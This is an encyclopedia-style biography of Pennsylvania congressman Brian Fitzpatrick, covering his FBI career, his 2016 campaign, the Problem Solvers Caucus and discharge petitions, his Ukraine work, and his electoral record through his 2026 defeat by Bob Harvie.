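# Brian Fitzpatrick: FBI agent, Pennsylvania congressman and co-chair of the Problem Solvers Caucus

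## Education, FBI career and the 2016 election

Brian Kevin Fitzpatrick (born December 17, 1973) is an American lawyer, accountant and former FBI agent who has represented Bucks County, Pennsylvania, in the US House of Representatives since January 3, 2017. A Republican, he sits on the House Intelligence Committee and co-chairs the Problem Solvers Caucus, a House group founded in January 2017 to work out positions that members of both parties can support. The Democrat Bob Harvie defeated him on November 3, 2026, and Fitzpatrick will leave office when his term ends on January 3, 2027.

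His district covers all of Bucks County and a small part of Montgomery County, a mostly suburban area north of Philadelphia. It was Pennsylvania's 8th District (PA-8) when he first won it. A court ordered new district boundaries for the state in 2018, and nearly the same territory, with a larger part of Montgomery County, has been the 1st District (PA-1) since January 2019.

### Training

Fitzpatrick grew up in Levittown, in Bucks County, and graduated from Bishop Egan High School in Fairless Hills in 1992. The dates that follow come from his entry in the Biographical Directory of Congress, as reprinted by Voteview, a database of congressional votes. He earned a bachelor's degree in business administration from La Salle University in 1996. In 2001 he completed both a master's in business administration at Pennsylvania State University and a law degree at its Dickinson School of Law. He then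 worked as a judicial clerk in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania from 2001 to 2002.

He is also a certified public accountant. His campaign's *About Brian* page lists Pennsylvania licenses in law and accounting, and the Directory lists private legal practice and work as an accountant. Neither source gives dates for these.

### The FBI years

Accounts differ on how long Fitzpatrick served in the FBI. Philadelphia's public broadcaster, WHYY, reported in its October 2016 profile *Fitzpatrick says character and experience will win him 8th District seat* that he graduated from the FBI academy at Quantico, Virginia, in 2003 and spent 13 years with the bureau. He resigned in January 2016, so 13 years is about the longest he could have served after graduating.

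Brian Fitzpatrick's campaign gave higher figures in a 2016 press release. One paragraph credited him with "14 years with the FBI" and another with "nearly a decade and a half" as a supervisory special agent, an agent who leads investigations into crimes and threats to national security. A speaker's biography for a 2021 U.S. Chamber of Commerce event also gave 14 years, but as the total for his work as an agent and a prosecutor. Fourteen years before January 2016 was January 2002, during his clerkship. He also could not have been a supervisor for the whole period, because he joined as a new academy graduate.

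Fitzpatrick's prosecutions are the best-documented part of his record. He worked for a time as a Special Assistant US Attorney, a lawyer, often lent by another agency, who works alongside the regular federal prosecutors. In May 2012 the Justice Department (2012) named him as one of three Special Assistant US Attorneys on a case in the Eastern District of Virginia about trafficking in khat, a stimulant grown in the Horn of Africa. He was midway through his FBI service at the time, which suggests that the bureau had lent him out. *With second big ad buy, Bucks congressional race heads into home-stretch spending*, a September 2016 WHYY report, used public court documents to confirm that he had prosecuted dealers in drugs from crack to khat. His campaign said he had prosecuted "violent drug and gun offenders", but the campaign is the only source for the gun cases.

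Accounts differ on where he did this work. The Directory lists the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the Justice Department lists Virginia, and WHYY's *Endorsement battles heat up in Pa. congressional races*, from January 2016, lists California. *Race For Congress* (Sofield, 2016), an interview for a Bucks County news site, describes several cases in Virginia and the Philadelphia region. That fits the two official records and suggests that WHYY confused the location of this work with California, where he last worked as an agent.

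Much less is publicly known about his investigations, because the FBI discloses little about what individual agents do. He told WHYY that in his first posting, in Manhattan, he helped with "Operation City Lights," a corruption case against New York state lawmakers and labor leaders accused of rigging bids. A 2006 indictment posted by the City of New York, involving street-lighting contractors and the union local whose members worked for them, is probably from the same case, but the account of Fitzpatrick's role is his own.

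Fitzpatrick went to Iraq for counterterrorism work. He told WHYY that he spent three or four months there in 2007 and 2008 interviewing members of al-Qaeda. In a 2016 television ad, he described himself as an agent "sent to Iraq to fight terrorists." His spokesman, Aaron Clark, clarified to WHYY that the work consisted of a few months of interrogations. Biographies place him in Mosul and describe him as embedded with US Special Forces. The Special Forces claim appears in the Chamber of Commerce text and in POPVOX's *Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick*, a profile that follows the wording of his official biography. Everything known about the Iraq posting comes from Fitzpatrick or people who worked for him.

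Fitzpatrick was later posted to Kyiv. In January 2016 he said he had decided to run for Congress while on assignment in Ukraine the previous summer, according to a Philadelphia Inquirer article by Justine McDaniel. (The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the House Democrats' campaign arm, reposted the article in full as *ICYMI*.) He has described his foreign work only in general terms. In *Take Five*, a 2017 interview with the congressional newspaper Roll Call, he said his favorite part of the job was working on corruption and counterterrorism cases out of embassies with foreign police officers and officials.

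Counterintelligence, the work of countering foreign spies, has the least support of all. It appears in the 2021 biography, by which time Fitzpatrick had joined the Intelligence Committee. The 2016 campaign release mentions only political corruption and counterterrorism, though the campaign had good reason to list counterintelligence too.

### The Public Corruption Unit and election crimes

According to McDaniel, Fitzpatrick gave up a position in the FBI's Public Corruption Unit to run. The unit deals with officials who abuse their office. It also has a role in elections, which the FBI's *Public Corruption* page called "important but limited." States run U.S. elections, and the FBI can step in only when an offense becomes federal, such as when a federal candidate is on the ballot, an election official abuses his duties, or someone registers voters fraudulently. The bureau sorts these offenses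 into campaign finance crimes, voter and ballot fraud, and civil rights violations.

Fitzpatrick led the FBI's Campaign Finance and Election Crimes Enforcement program. A typical campaign finance case concerns a donor who gives a federal candidate more than the law allows. FBI agents investigate these cases but do not decide alone which ones go to court. The Justice Department set up a Public Integrity Section in 1976 to oversee corruption prosecutions, and in 1980 it created an Election Crimes Branch within the section to supervise election cases across the country. The section's lawyers prosecute some cases and advise agents and local prosecutors on others.

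Waring (2016), covering the campaign launch for a local paper in *WirePOLITICS*, described Fitzpatrick as a national supervisor for the unit who also led the election crimes program. His campaign used the grander title "national director." His biographies do not date either post, and the press reports are hard to reconcile. The 2021 biography places the unit at FBI headquarters, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rep. Fitzpatrick's brother will run to replace him* described him as returning to Pennsylvania from FBI work in California. Sofield wrote of corruption work in New York, California and Washington. The only firm date is January 2016, when his FBI career ended.

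When Roll Call asked Fitzpatrick what the FBI had taught him, he said he had "spent my career arresting politicians." That description leaves out the drug cases and the months in Iraq, and City Lights is the only corruption investigation he described to WHYY. He also told Roll Call that seeing Congress from FBI headquarters had shaped his support for term limits, abolishing congressional pensions and changing how states draw districts.

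According to his biographies, the Federal Law Enforcement Foundation also named him "Investigator of the Year," and in 2015 he was among the first recipients of the FBI Director's Leadership Award.

Fitzpatrick, who was 42, could not rejoin the FBI after leaving because it does not hire agents past the age of 36, he told Roll Call. Sofield reported that he was seven years short of full retirement. He still speaks as a former agent but does not always defend the FBI's leaders. In an interview covered in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Brian Fitzpatrick talks Trump’s ‘lack of moral clarity’* (2026), he called the state of the FBI under its director, Kash Patel, "heartbreaking" and said he believed two administrations in a row had turned the Justice Department into a weapon.

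### His brother's seat

Fitzpatrick sought the seat held by his older brother, Michael (Mike) Fitzpatrick. Mike had been a Bucks County commissioner from 1995 until he entered Congress in January 2005. He lost the seat in 2006 to the Democrat Patrick Murphy by about 1,500 votes out of nearly 250,000, and won it back from Murphy in 2010. During the 2010 campaign, Mike promised to serve no more than four terms in all, and he kept the promise by not running in 2016. He died in January 2020.

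Mike Fitzpatrick's retirement opened one of the few districts in the country divided almost evenly between the parties. He had won 62 percent of the vote in 2014, which made the seat look safer than it was. Scott Petri, a state representative with dozens of local endorsements, was the Republican favorite to succeed him.

Brian Fitzpatrick announced his candidacy on January 21, 2016, a week after leaving the FBI and ten days after the county recorded a deed for a Bucks County home in his name. He called himself a "problem-solver" and, Waring reported, named national security as the issue of the year. Petri dropped out in less than two weeks. By February 11, the county Republican committee had endorsed Fitzpatrick and the party's national House campaign committee was backing him. He had his first successes before he had a campaign website, according to WHYY's *Upstart congressional candidate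 secures unofficial GOP backing for 8th District in Bucks*.

The speed of all this raised a question under the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from running for partisan office. The ban also covers preliminary steps that others take for them with their consent. On March 4 Scott Bland of Politico, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Mike Fitzpatrick had been calling local Republicans to promote his brother while Brian was still an agent. One of the sources had received such a call. House Democrats reposted this article too, in the DCCC's *ICYMI* (2016), under a hostile introduction. WHYY had already heard from several people about calls to party leaders when it reported Petri's withdrawal in *Petri out in Bucks County congressional race*.

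There is therefore fairly good evidence that the calls were made. Whether they broke the law depended on whether Brian Fitzpatrick had authorized them or known of them, and nobody produced evidence that he had. Larry Noble, a former general counsel of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, told Politico that it was hard to imagine a brother soliciting support unprompted, but he was inferring this from how families behave. Fitzpatrick said he had not discussed a campaign until after he resigned, and he told Sofield that the allegations were "1,000 percent made up." A Bucks County resident planned a formal complaint, but the office that handles Hatch Act cases told McDaniel that it has no jurisdiction over people who have left government.

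Fitzpatrick won the Republican primary on April 26 with 78.4 percent of the vote, defeating Andy Warren, a former county commissioner, and Marc Duome, a neuropsychologist. In the Democratic primary, Steve Santarsiero, a state representative, beat Shaughnessy Naughton, a businesswoman, by 59.8 to 40.2 percent.

### The family name and "the security path"

Santarsiero mainly accused Fitzpatrick of coming home from California to inherit a seat. Santarsiero's campaign began making this charge before the primary, with a parody website about a surfing "California Brian" that included altered photographs and an invented letter from the candidate. According to PoliticsPA's *PA-8*, the state Republican Party complained to the FEC that the site impersonated a candidate. Fitzpatrick later backed legislation against election deepfakes, a much more sophisticated kind of fake in which AI-made or AI-altered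 video, audio or images show real people saying or doing things they did not.

In a debate on October 13, Santarsiero made the point with a joke about the Beach Boys' singer, saying that if his opponent's name were Brian Wilson, "he'd still be living in a beach house in California." Fitzpatrick told WHYY that the family connection was irrelevant because the brothers had chosen different careers: "He took the local government path, and I took the security path." He responded to the charge about residence by saying that he had spent only six of his 42 years outside the district, while working for the FBI.

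Sofield reported that figure as the years Fitzpatrick had lived elsewhere, but the campaign told WHYY that he had *maintained a residence* in Bucks County for all but six years of his life. He could have kept a home there while working elsewhere for longer, since his assignments included Manhattan, Iraq and California. There was no real dispute about his roots in the county, where he grew up.

The charge about the name was harder to dismiss, because some of the people making it were Republicans. Warren told Politico that nobody called Smith could have walked into the county party three weeks before its endorsement meetings and won its support. Rob Gleason, the state party chairman, made the same point to the Inquirer, though not as a criticism, saying, "People vote names." In the fall, the campaign answered the attacks with a six-figure television ad in which Mike Fitzpatrick vouched for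 his brother from the family home in Levittown. "The security path" describes the career accurately enough, but the family connection is the most plausible explanation for how a first-time candidate displaced a front-runner in about twelve days.

In the general election, the Congressional Leadership Fund, a Republican group, pledged $2.1 million for ads against Santarsiero. Fitzpatrick ran on his security background, a balanced-budget amendment and zero-based budgeting, which requires every department to justify all its spending from scratch each year. He supported same-sex marriage and opposed federal money for Planned Parenthood. Roll Call's forecasters still rated the race a tossup on Election Day, according to the newspaper's *Republican Brian Fitzpatrick Elected in Pennsylvania’s 8th District* (2016).

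Fitzpatrick won by 54.4 to 45.6 percent. Donald Trump finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead of Hillary Clinton in the same district, so Fitzpatrick's margin was more than eight points better than Trump's. Some of those extra votes surely came from people used to voting for a Fitzpatrick, and others from people who liked an FBI agent with moderate positions, but the vote totals don't show how many came from each group. Fitzpatrick himself did not vote for Trump and instead wrote in Mike Pence, Trump's running mate.

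## Committee work and the Problem Solvers Caucus

House committees decide whether most bills go any further, so a member's seats say a good deal about what he can do. Fitzpatrick spent his first term (2017–2019) partly on Homeland Security and Small Business. His longer assignments were these:

| Committee | His years | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | 2017–2023 | Diplomacy, foreign aid, arms sales and many sanctions |
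| Transportation and Infrastructure | 2019–2023 | Highways, transit, aviation and waterways |
| Intelligence | Since 2021 | Oversight of the intelligence agencies and the bill that authorizes their budgets |
| Ways and Means | Since 2023 | Taxes, tariffs, Social Security and much of Medicare |

He was on Transportation when Congress passed the 2021 infrastructure law, which he supported and most of his party opposed. On Ways and Means, usually considered the most powerful of the four committees, he shared responsibility for the health insurance tax credits over which he later fought his own leaders. He chairs the Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the CIA, but little of his work on Intelligence is public because the committee meets mostly behind closed doors.

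### Ukraine

Fitzpatrick has worked harder on Ukraine than on any other foreign policy subject. He knew the country from his FBI posting in Kyiv, and he co-chairs the Congressional Ukraine Caucus, an informal group that can promote bills but has no formal power over them. In April 2025 he spent several days in Ukraine, where he visited the front and met one-on-one with President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to Ripon Advance's *Fitzpatrick visits Ukraine, meets with Zelenskyy* (2025).

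That November, Bloomberg obtained the transcript of a call in which Steve Witkoff, President Trump's special envoy, appeared to coach an adviser to Vladimir Putin on how to win Trump over. Fitzpatrick called it a major problem, CBS News reported. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who often works with him, said Witkoff should be fired.

The House moved further toward their position on June 4, 2026, when it passed the Ukraine Support Act by 226 to 195, fourteen months after Democrats introduced it. According to Ripon Advance's *Fitzpatrick, Bacon, Kiley applaud House passage of bipartisan, pro-Ukraine measure* (2026), the bill would set up a reconstruction trust fund, revive the president's authority to lend or lease weapons to Ukraine, and penalize Russia. The bill then went to the Senate.

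A sanctions bill got all the way through. The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, named for the late senator, passed the Senate by 86 to 11 on August 7, and the House cleared it on September 16. A press release from the Office of Congressman Brian Fitzpatrick (2026) lists its main targets:

- Russian banks, and some foreign banks that do significant business with them
- the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carries Russian oil around existing sanctions
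- countries that buy the most Russian energy, which may face extra tariffs

The president can end the Russia sanctions permanently only after certifying that Russia has stopped fighting and signed a peace agreement that Ukraine's government accepts. Congress can review that decision.

Fitzpatrick campaigned for the bill, and his office credits him with helping to lead it through Congress. It would probably have passed without him, because it had 86 Senate votes and the administration's support.

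On October 9 the Treasury Department further weakened the pressure on Russia by licensing imports of Russian diesel, despite a 2022 law that bans Russian energy imports. Two weeks later Fitzpatrick, Bacon and the Democrat Marie Gluesenkamp Perez introduced the Ronald Reagan Peace Through Strength Act, which would cancel the license and forbid new ones. It would also require intelligence agencies to support Ukraine's defense and to tell the congressional intelligence committees within 24 hours if that support stopped. The White House had previously suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025.

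Catalini (2026) noted in *Fitzpatrick’s Trumpless midterm strategy could fail* that Fitzpatrick had already voted against the president on tariffs, tax legislation and war powers in Iran. The diesel bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027.

Fitzpatrick's defeat in November removed one of the Intelligence Committee's more active supporters of Ukraine. The committee lost three members in the midterms, according to *House intelligence and national security hawks suffer major losses* (Bullis, 2026). On December 3 Fitzpatrick recorded a joint interview with three other departing Republicans: Bacon, Michael McCaul of Texas and Mike Turner of Ohio. McCaul had chaired Foreign Affairs, and Turner had chaired Intelligence. CBS broadcast part of it on December 6, according to *Transcript* (CBS News, 2026). The host, Margaret Brennan, opened the program by promising their thoughts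 on Ukraine and "the isolationist wing of their party", according to the transcript reposted in *Face The Nation 12-06-2026* (Christopher, 2026).

### How the caucus works

The Problem Solvers Caucus grew out of informal meetings that No Labels, a centrist political organization, held for members of both parties. Kurt Schrader, an Oregon Democrat, and Reid Ribble, a Wisconsin Republican, were its first co-chairs, when it was still a loose group. It became an organized House caucus in January 2017 under Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Tom Reed, a New York Republican.

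Fitzpatrick succeeded Reed as co-chair in January 2021 and served alongside Gottheimer until January 2025, when the New York Democrat Tom Suozzi replaced Gottheimer. Fitzpatrick and Suozzi often appear on television together. In a joint CBS interview in May 2026, Fitzpatrick called gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor a party, "corrosive" to democracy (*Reps. Brian Fitzpatrick and Tom Suozzi on "Face the Nation"*, reposted by Villamar, 2026). Three weeks later, both men appeared on CNN's *State of the Union* (2026).

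To keep the parties balanced, a new member can join the caucus only at the same time as someone from the other party. The numbers can still become uneven when members leave Congress. In March 2025 the caucus had 26 Democrats and 23 Republicans, one of them a non-voting delegate from Guam.

Reed and Gottheimer explained in 2017 that the caucus endorses a proposal only if 75 percent of all members and 51 percent of each party's members support it. With the March 2025 membership, that would mean 37 members, including at least 14 Democrats and 12 Republicans.

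Members promise to vote together for whatever clears this threshold, but they do not always do so. On May 18, 2021, the caucus endorsed a bill to create a bipartisan commission on the January 6 attack on the Capitol. When the House voted the next day, only 18 of the 28 Republicans in the caucus supported it. That was 64 percent, compared with 9 percent of other House Republicans. Some of that gap must exist because the caucus attracts moderates, who were more likely to favor a commission anyway.

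Without an endorsement, members have no commitment to each other. In March 2025, with a government shutdown approaching, Suozzi told CBS News' *Face the Nation* that he would vote against a stopgap funding bill because there had been "no outreach on a bipartisan basis." Fitzpatrick was undecided, according to the program's summary. The bill passed within days; Fitzpatrick voted for it and Suozzi voted against it.

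The caucus's worst split came in October 2023, when a small group of hard-right Republicans moved to remove Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, for passing a bipartisan bill to keep the government open. Every Democrat who voted, including those in the caucus, voted to remove him, as did Nancy Mace, a Republican member of the caucus. The other Republicans in the caucus felt that their Democratic colleagues had let a Speaker be removed for doing exactly what the caucus asks of leaders. The Democrats replied that McCarthy had opposed certifying the 2020 election. For about a year afterward the caucus worked only in small groups, and it did not meet as a whole until after the 2024 elections.

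In 2023 many of the caucus's Democrats turned against No Labels, which had founded the caucus, because the group was exploring a third-party presidential ticket.

### Forcing a vote: the discharge petition

An endorsement cannot bring a bill to the House floor. The majority party's leaders control the schedule, and they can hold back a bill even if most members would vote for it. The discharge petition is the main way around them:

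1. A bill has to spend at least 30 legislative days in committee. These are days on which the House meets, so they can take months.
2. Sponsors usually write a special rule as well. This is a resolution that sets the terms of debate and can replace the bill's text. The rule has to wait seven legislative days in the Rules Committee.
3. A member files the petition, and supporters sign it in person while the House is in session. Their names are public.
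4. When a majority of the House has signed (218 if all seats are filled), the list closes. Another seven legislative days must pass, which gives leaders time to negotiate or bring up a bill of their own.
5. Any signer can then announce a motion to bring the matter up, and the Speaker has to schedule it within two legislative days.
6. If a majority votes for the motion, the House takes up the rule and then the bill. The Senate has no obligation to do anything with the result.

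Most of the difficulty is in step 3, where members of the majority party have to defy their own leaders in public, often on a bill written by the minority.

Fitzpatrick faced that choice in December 2025. During the Covid pandemic, Congress had increased the tax credits that help people pay for insurance bought through the Affordable Care Act, or Obamacare, and the increase was due to end on December 31. In mid-November, Suozzi and Bacon discussed the deadline on behalf of the caucus in a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2025). Republican leaders had no plan to extend the higher credits.

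Fitzpatrick proposed a two-year extension with an income limit and anti-fraud measures, and he filed a discharge petition to force a vote on it. Democratic leaders kept to their own petition for a three-year extension without those changes, so his fell well short of the 218 signatures it needed. He then asked for a vote on his plan as an amendment to a Republican health bill, but the Rules Committee refused.

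On December 17 he signed the Democrats' petition, as did Republicans Mike Lawler of New York and Rob Bresnahan and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania. With the 214 Democrats who signed, this brought the total to 218 signatures. Fitzpatrick reasoned that a three-year extension without reforms was worse than his own plan but better than letting the credits expire.

They still expired before the House voted, because the seven-day wait and the holiday recess pushed the vote into January. On January 8, 2026, the House passed the three-year extension by 230 to 196, with 17 Republicans in favor. A three-year extension had already failed in the Senate in December, with 51 of the 60 votes it needed. The House vote did not win over enough senators, and bipartisan Senate talks on a compromise broke down.

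The petition succeeded procedurally but failed to change policy. It proved that a House majority supported an extension, which the leadership's control of the schedule had hidden. The four signatures added on December 17 would have been more useful in November or early December, but Fitzpatrick spent those weeks on a compromise that neither party's leaders wanted.

Fitzpatrick had filed an earlier petition in March 2024, when Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, would not bring up a large foreign aid package that the Senate had passed. The petition was for a smaller bill, the Defending Borders, Defending Democracies Act. It offered $47.7 billion for Ukraine, $10.4 billion for Israel and $4.9 billion for allies in the Indo-Pacific, and it would have made asylum seekers wait in Mexico for their court dates. Neither his petition nor the Democrats' petition for the Senate package reached a majority.

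In April, Johnson gave way and brought separate aid bills to the floor himself. The Ukraine bill, worth about $61 billion, passed 311 to 112 and became law that month. It's hard to say how much the petitions influenced his decision. They showed that he could lose control of the issue, but he was also under pressure from the Senate, the White House and Ukraine's worsening position at the front.

In both cases Fitzpatrick's own petition attracted too few Democrats, who had less reason to accept his terms while a bill with fewer conditions was available. The cases differed in the Senate, which had already passed an aid package in 2024 but had already rejected the extension in 2025.

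### Measures of his record

The best-known measure of Fitzpatrick's record is the Bipartisan Index, a yearly score by the Lugar Center and Georgetown University. It counts how often members of the other party cosponsor a member's bills and how often the member cosponsors theirs. Fitzpatrick ranked second in the House for 2017–2018 and then moved up to first. For 2024, he ranked first for the fifth straight year.

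Votewiser's *Brian K. Fitzpatrick PA Republican Representative*, a page on a site that tracks members' records, credits him with cosponsoring 1,278 measures in the current Congress, of which 897, or 70 percent, were introduced by members of another party. His own bills typically have at least one Democratic cosponsor. In September 2026, for instance, he and two other caucus members, the Republican Young Kim and the Democrat Jared Golden, proposed stricter rules against representatives profiting from projects they fund in their districts.

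Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort, though, and a member can cosponsor hundreds that will never get a vote. Votes, which the index does not count, are a better test of his willingness to cross party lines. In 2021 and 2022, Fitzpatrick voted for President Biden's position 70 percent of the time, more than any other House Republican. Democrats controlled the House in those years and chose what came to the floor, so a Republican willing to vote with them had many chances to do so.

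His legislative record is much more modest when measured by the number of laws, since Congress has enacted only three bills with Fitzpatrick as main sponsor in almost ten years. One of them is the INTERDICT Act, which Trump signed in January 2018, during Fitzpatrick's first term. Fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts, was entering the country in small packages that are difficult to search. The act authorized $9 million for Customs and Border Protection to buy more chemical screening devices and staff the laboratories that analyze what they find. The bill was narrow, its subject suited a former drug prosecutor, and hardly anyone opposed it.

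None of the 88 measures he has introduced since January 2025 has become law under his name, according to Votewiser. Such counts exclude text that Congress copies into larger bills, which is how many proposals now pass. Even so, three laws is a small number next to five years at the top of the Bipartisan Index, which was designed to measure how a member works rather than results.

### Does the caucus change outcomes?

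Critics say the caucus produces plans and press conferences but seldom changes outcomes, and its first big effort fits that description. In August 2017, its 43 members agreed on a plan to steady the health insurance markets. The plan would have continued federal payments that lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs, created a fund to help states cover their most expensive patients, and exempted more businesses from having to insure their workers. Congress did not pass it, and the Trump administration stopped the payments that October.

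The proposed commission on the January 6 attack got further. It passed the House with 35 Republican votes, more than half of them from the caucus, and then failed in the Senate. As with the insurance subsidies, the caucus, or some of its members, helped build a majority in the House but lost to the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which a House group can do little about.

The caucus has a better claim to credit for the 2021 infrastructure law, which provided $1.2 trillion for roads, bridges, transit, water systems and broadband. Senators of both parties negotiated the text, so the caucus was not its main author, but its members helped pass it in the House. The bill passed 228 to 206 on November 5, 2021, with six Democrats voting no and thirteen Republicans, including Fitzpatrick, Reed and Bacon, voting yes. If all thirteen had voted no, the bill would have failed that night. Democratic leaders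 might have won over their own defectors later, but only by changing the bill or the deal around it.

An earlier success came after the 2018 elections, when the caucus used the Democrats' need for votes in the coming contest for Speaker to win changes to House rules. One change created a "consensus calendar" for bills with very broad support. Some on the left objected that the changes would weaken Nancy Pelosi, the incoming Speaker.

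The caucus's main claim for 2026 is an "affordability agenda", a collection of bills meant to lower household costs. In a November 18 post reproduced by Votewiser, Fitzpatrick wrote that four of the bills were already law, but he did not name them. It is impossible to tell how much credit the caucus deserves without knowing which bills they were and whether they had been unlikely to pass before the caucus endorsed them.

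Members have a stronger reply in the votes they have forced. Three of the four Republicans who completed the petition on insurance subsidies (all but Mackenzie) were on the caucus's March 2025 roster. When the majority is small, three or four members who are willing to anger their leaders are enough to force a vote, even without the 75 percent endorsement or the support of most of the caucus.

Fitzpatrick kept using petitions after he lost his seat. On November 12 he announced that the House had passed the Major Richard Star Act after a petition forced a vote. The act would stop the government from reducing the retirement pay of many combat-wounded veterans by a dollar for every dollar of disability compensation they receive. It still needs the Senate's approval before January 3, 2027. On November 17 he said he had signed a petition to extend protected status for people from the Middle East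 who had helped Americans there, some of whom he had worked with as an interrogator.

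## How he held a swing district and lost it in 2026

Fitzpatrick defended his seat five times, winning the first four races and losing the fifth. The Democratic candidate for president or governor carried his district in all five years, so each time he needed votes from people who did not vote for the Republican in that race.

| Year | Opponent | Fitzpatrick | Opponent's share | Top of the ballot in the district |
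|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Scott Wallace | 51.3% | 48.7% | Governor: Tom Wolf (D), 58–40 |
| 2020 | Christina Finello | 56.6% | 43.4% | President: Joe Biden (D), 52–47 |
| 2022 | Ashley Ehasz | 54.9% | 45.1% | Governor: Josh Shapiro (D), 59–39 |
| 2024 | Ashley Ehasz | 56.4% | 43.6% | President: Kamala Harris (D), 50–49 |
| 2026 | Bob Harvie | 47.1% | 52.9% | Governor: Josh Shapiro (D), 62–36 |

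The last column uses the district's present boundaries, which differ only slightly from those of 2018 and 2020.

### The 2018 map

In February 2018 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania replaced the state's congressional map, which it had ruled an unconstitutional partisan gerrymander. Fitzpatrick's district was already one of the more regularly shaped, so the court changed it little, but the new lines moved it slightly to the left. Trump had barely won the old district in 2016, while Clinton would have won the new one by about two points.

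The other Pennsylvania Republicans in Congress challenged the new map in court, but Fitzpatrick did not join the lawsuit. He said that independent citizen panels should draw districts, not elected officials of either party.

Democrats did very well that November, and Wallace, who ran a charitable foundation, had plenty of money, but Fitzpatrick beat him by about 8,300 votes. He carried Bucks County by about 12,000, so he lost the Montgomery County part of the district by nearly 4,000. Only two other House Republicans, John Katko of New York and Will Hurd of Texas, won re-election that year in districts that Clinton had carried.

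### Running ahead of his party

"We've always been a ticket-splitting district," Fitzpatrick told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) after he won by 13 points while Biden carried the district. Election returns support this and show that other Republicans benefited too. In 2024 the district voted narrowly for Harris but gave the Republican candidates for attorney general, auditor general and treasurer about 52 percent each, and Fitzpatrick 56.4 percent. Any Republican whom voters did not associate with Trump could therefore have gained much of Fitzpatrick's advantage over Trump that year, and perhaps four points of it were due to Fitzpatrick himself.

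Organized labor helped Fitzpatrick, though unions usually back Democrats. Even in 2026, with control of the House at stake, he had the endorsements of the state AFL-CIO, the Pennsylvania State Education Association (the state's largest teachers' union) and the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The Pennsylvania branch of the American Federation of Teachers, the other big teachers' union, endorsed Harvie.

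He moved furthest from his party on guns. In 2018 he was the only Republican endorsed by the gun control group that Gabby Giffords, a former Democratic congresswoman, founded after surviving a shooting. In 2021 he was one of eight House Republicans who voted to require background checks on more gun sales, and in 2022 he was one of two who voted to ban assault weapons. The National Rifle Association's political arm gave him an "F" that year, the only one it gave a Republican in Congress.

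Positions like these drew primary challengers from his right. Dean Malik took 31 percent of the vote in the 2018 Republican primary, and Fitzpatrick later beat Andrew Meehan, a staunch Trump supporter, in 2020, Alex Entin in 2022 and Mark Houck in 2024. None came close enough to make him change course, and being called too moderate by a primary opponent does a congressman little harm with swing voters in November.

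Fitzpatrick also avoided the media in 2024, along with questions about whether he supported Trump, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick wins reelection, defeating Democratic challenger Ashley Ehasz* (2024). He wrote in Nikki Haley for president that year. In 2020 he had voted for Trump, who had endorsed him. After the local news site LevittownNow obtained audio of that endorsement, Fitzpatrick's office removed the site from its press release list.

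### For and against Trump

Fitzpatrick sided with his party on some of the most important votes of Trump's first term. He voted for the 2017 tax law, which passed the House with no Democratic votes, and against both impeachments, in 2019 and 2021. Before the second impeachment vote, he introduced a resolution to censure Trump for the rhetoric that led to the January 6 attack. A censure is a formal reprimand and would have left Trump in office.

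He was more willing to criticize the president's conduct, especially toward Russia and the FBI. In 2018 he said Trump should stop attacking the bureau and let Robert Mueller, the special counsel, finish his investigation. That July he said Vladimir Putin had "manipulated" Trump at their summit in Helsinki. A year later he was one of four House Republicans who voted to condemn Trump's remarks about four Democratic congresswomen.

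Fitzpatrick's biggest break with his party came over the 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. In May 2025 he voted for the House version, which passed by 215 to 214. The Senate then made deeper cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and to food assistance. In July he and Thomas Massie of Kentucky were the only House Republicans to vote against the revised bill, which passed by 218 to 214. His vote had mattered more in May, when a no from him would have defeated the House version, although Republican leaders would surely have tried again.

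Later in July he voted against a bill to cancel money that Congress had already approved, including funds for public broadcasting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that this bill also passed without his vote.

Fitzpatrick's position on the Iran war changed within a few months. In March 2026 he voted against a resolution to limit the war, calling it "irresponsibly drafted and dangerously overbroad." In April he introduced a resolution to withdraw US forces from the conflict, and in May, June and July he voted for measures similar to the one he had rejected. He explained that the War Powers Act of 1973 requires Congress to approve hostilities within 60 days. By that reasoning, the deadline had passed by May but not in March. His explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because in March he had objected to the resolution's drafting.

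Trump noticed the May vote. *After ousting foes in primaries, Trump threatens Philly-area Republican Brian Fitzpatrick* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that on May 20, the day after Massie lost his primary to a Trump-endorsed challenger, the president said of Fitzpatrick, without naming him, "He likes voting against Trump," and added, "It doesn't work out well." Fitzpatrick had run unopposed in Pennsylvania's May 19 primary, so Trump would have had to wait until 2028 to back a primary challenger against him. *Trump eyes more GOP targets for revenge in 2028* (Axios, 2026) listed Fitzpatrick as a possible target.

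Republican centrists told reporters Massie's defeat would not stop them from breaking with the White House, according to NOTUS's *House Republicans Downplay Impact of Massie's Defeat*. Fitzpatrick's votes on Iran in June and July suggest he, at least, meant it.

### The 2026 campaign

Harvie was better known locally than Fitzpatrick's earlier challengers. He had won two countywide elections as a Bucks County commissioner, after serving as a supervisor in Falls Township and teaching social studies at the county's technical high school. He came from Lower Bucks, the southern end of the county, where many of the district's swing voters live. In the May primary he beat Lucia Simonelli, a mathematician and climate policy expert, by 65 to 35 percent.

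Democrat Bob Harvie criticized Fitzpatrick during the campaign for holding no public town halls and for doing too little to stand up to Trump, especially on tariffs, gas prices and other things that raised the cost of living, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Bob Harvie wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Harvie held his own town halls about living costs. On primary night he said that Fitzpatrick had "perfected the art of the meaningless gesture," LevittownNow reported in *Bob Harvie Secures Democratic Nod To Face Brian Fitzpatrick In Congressional Race* (2026).

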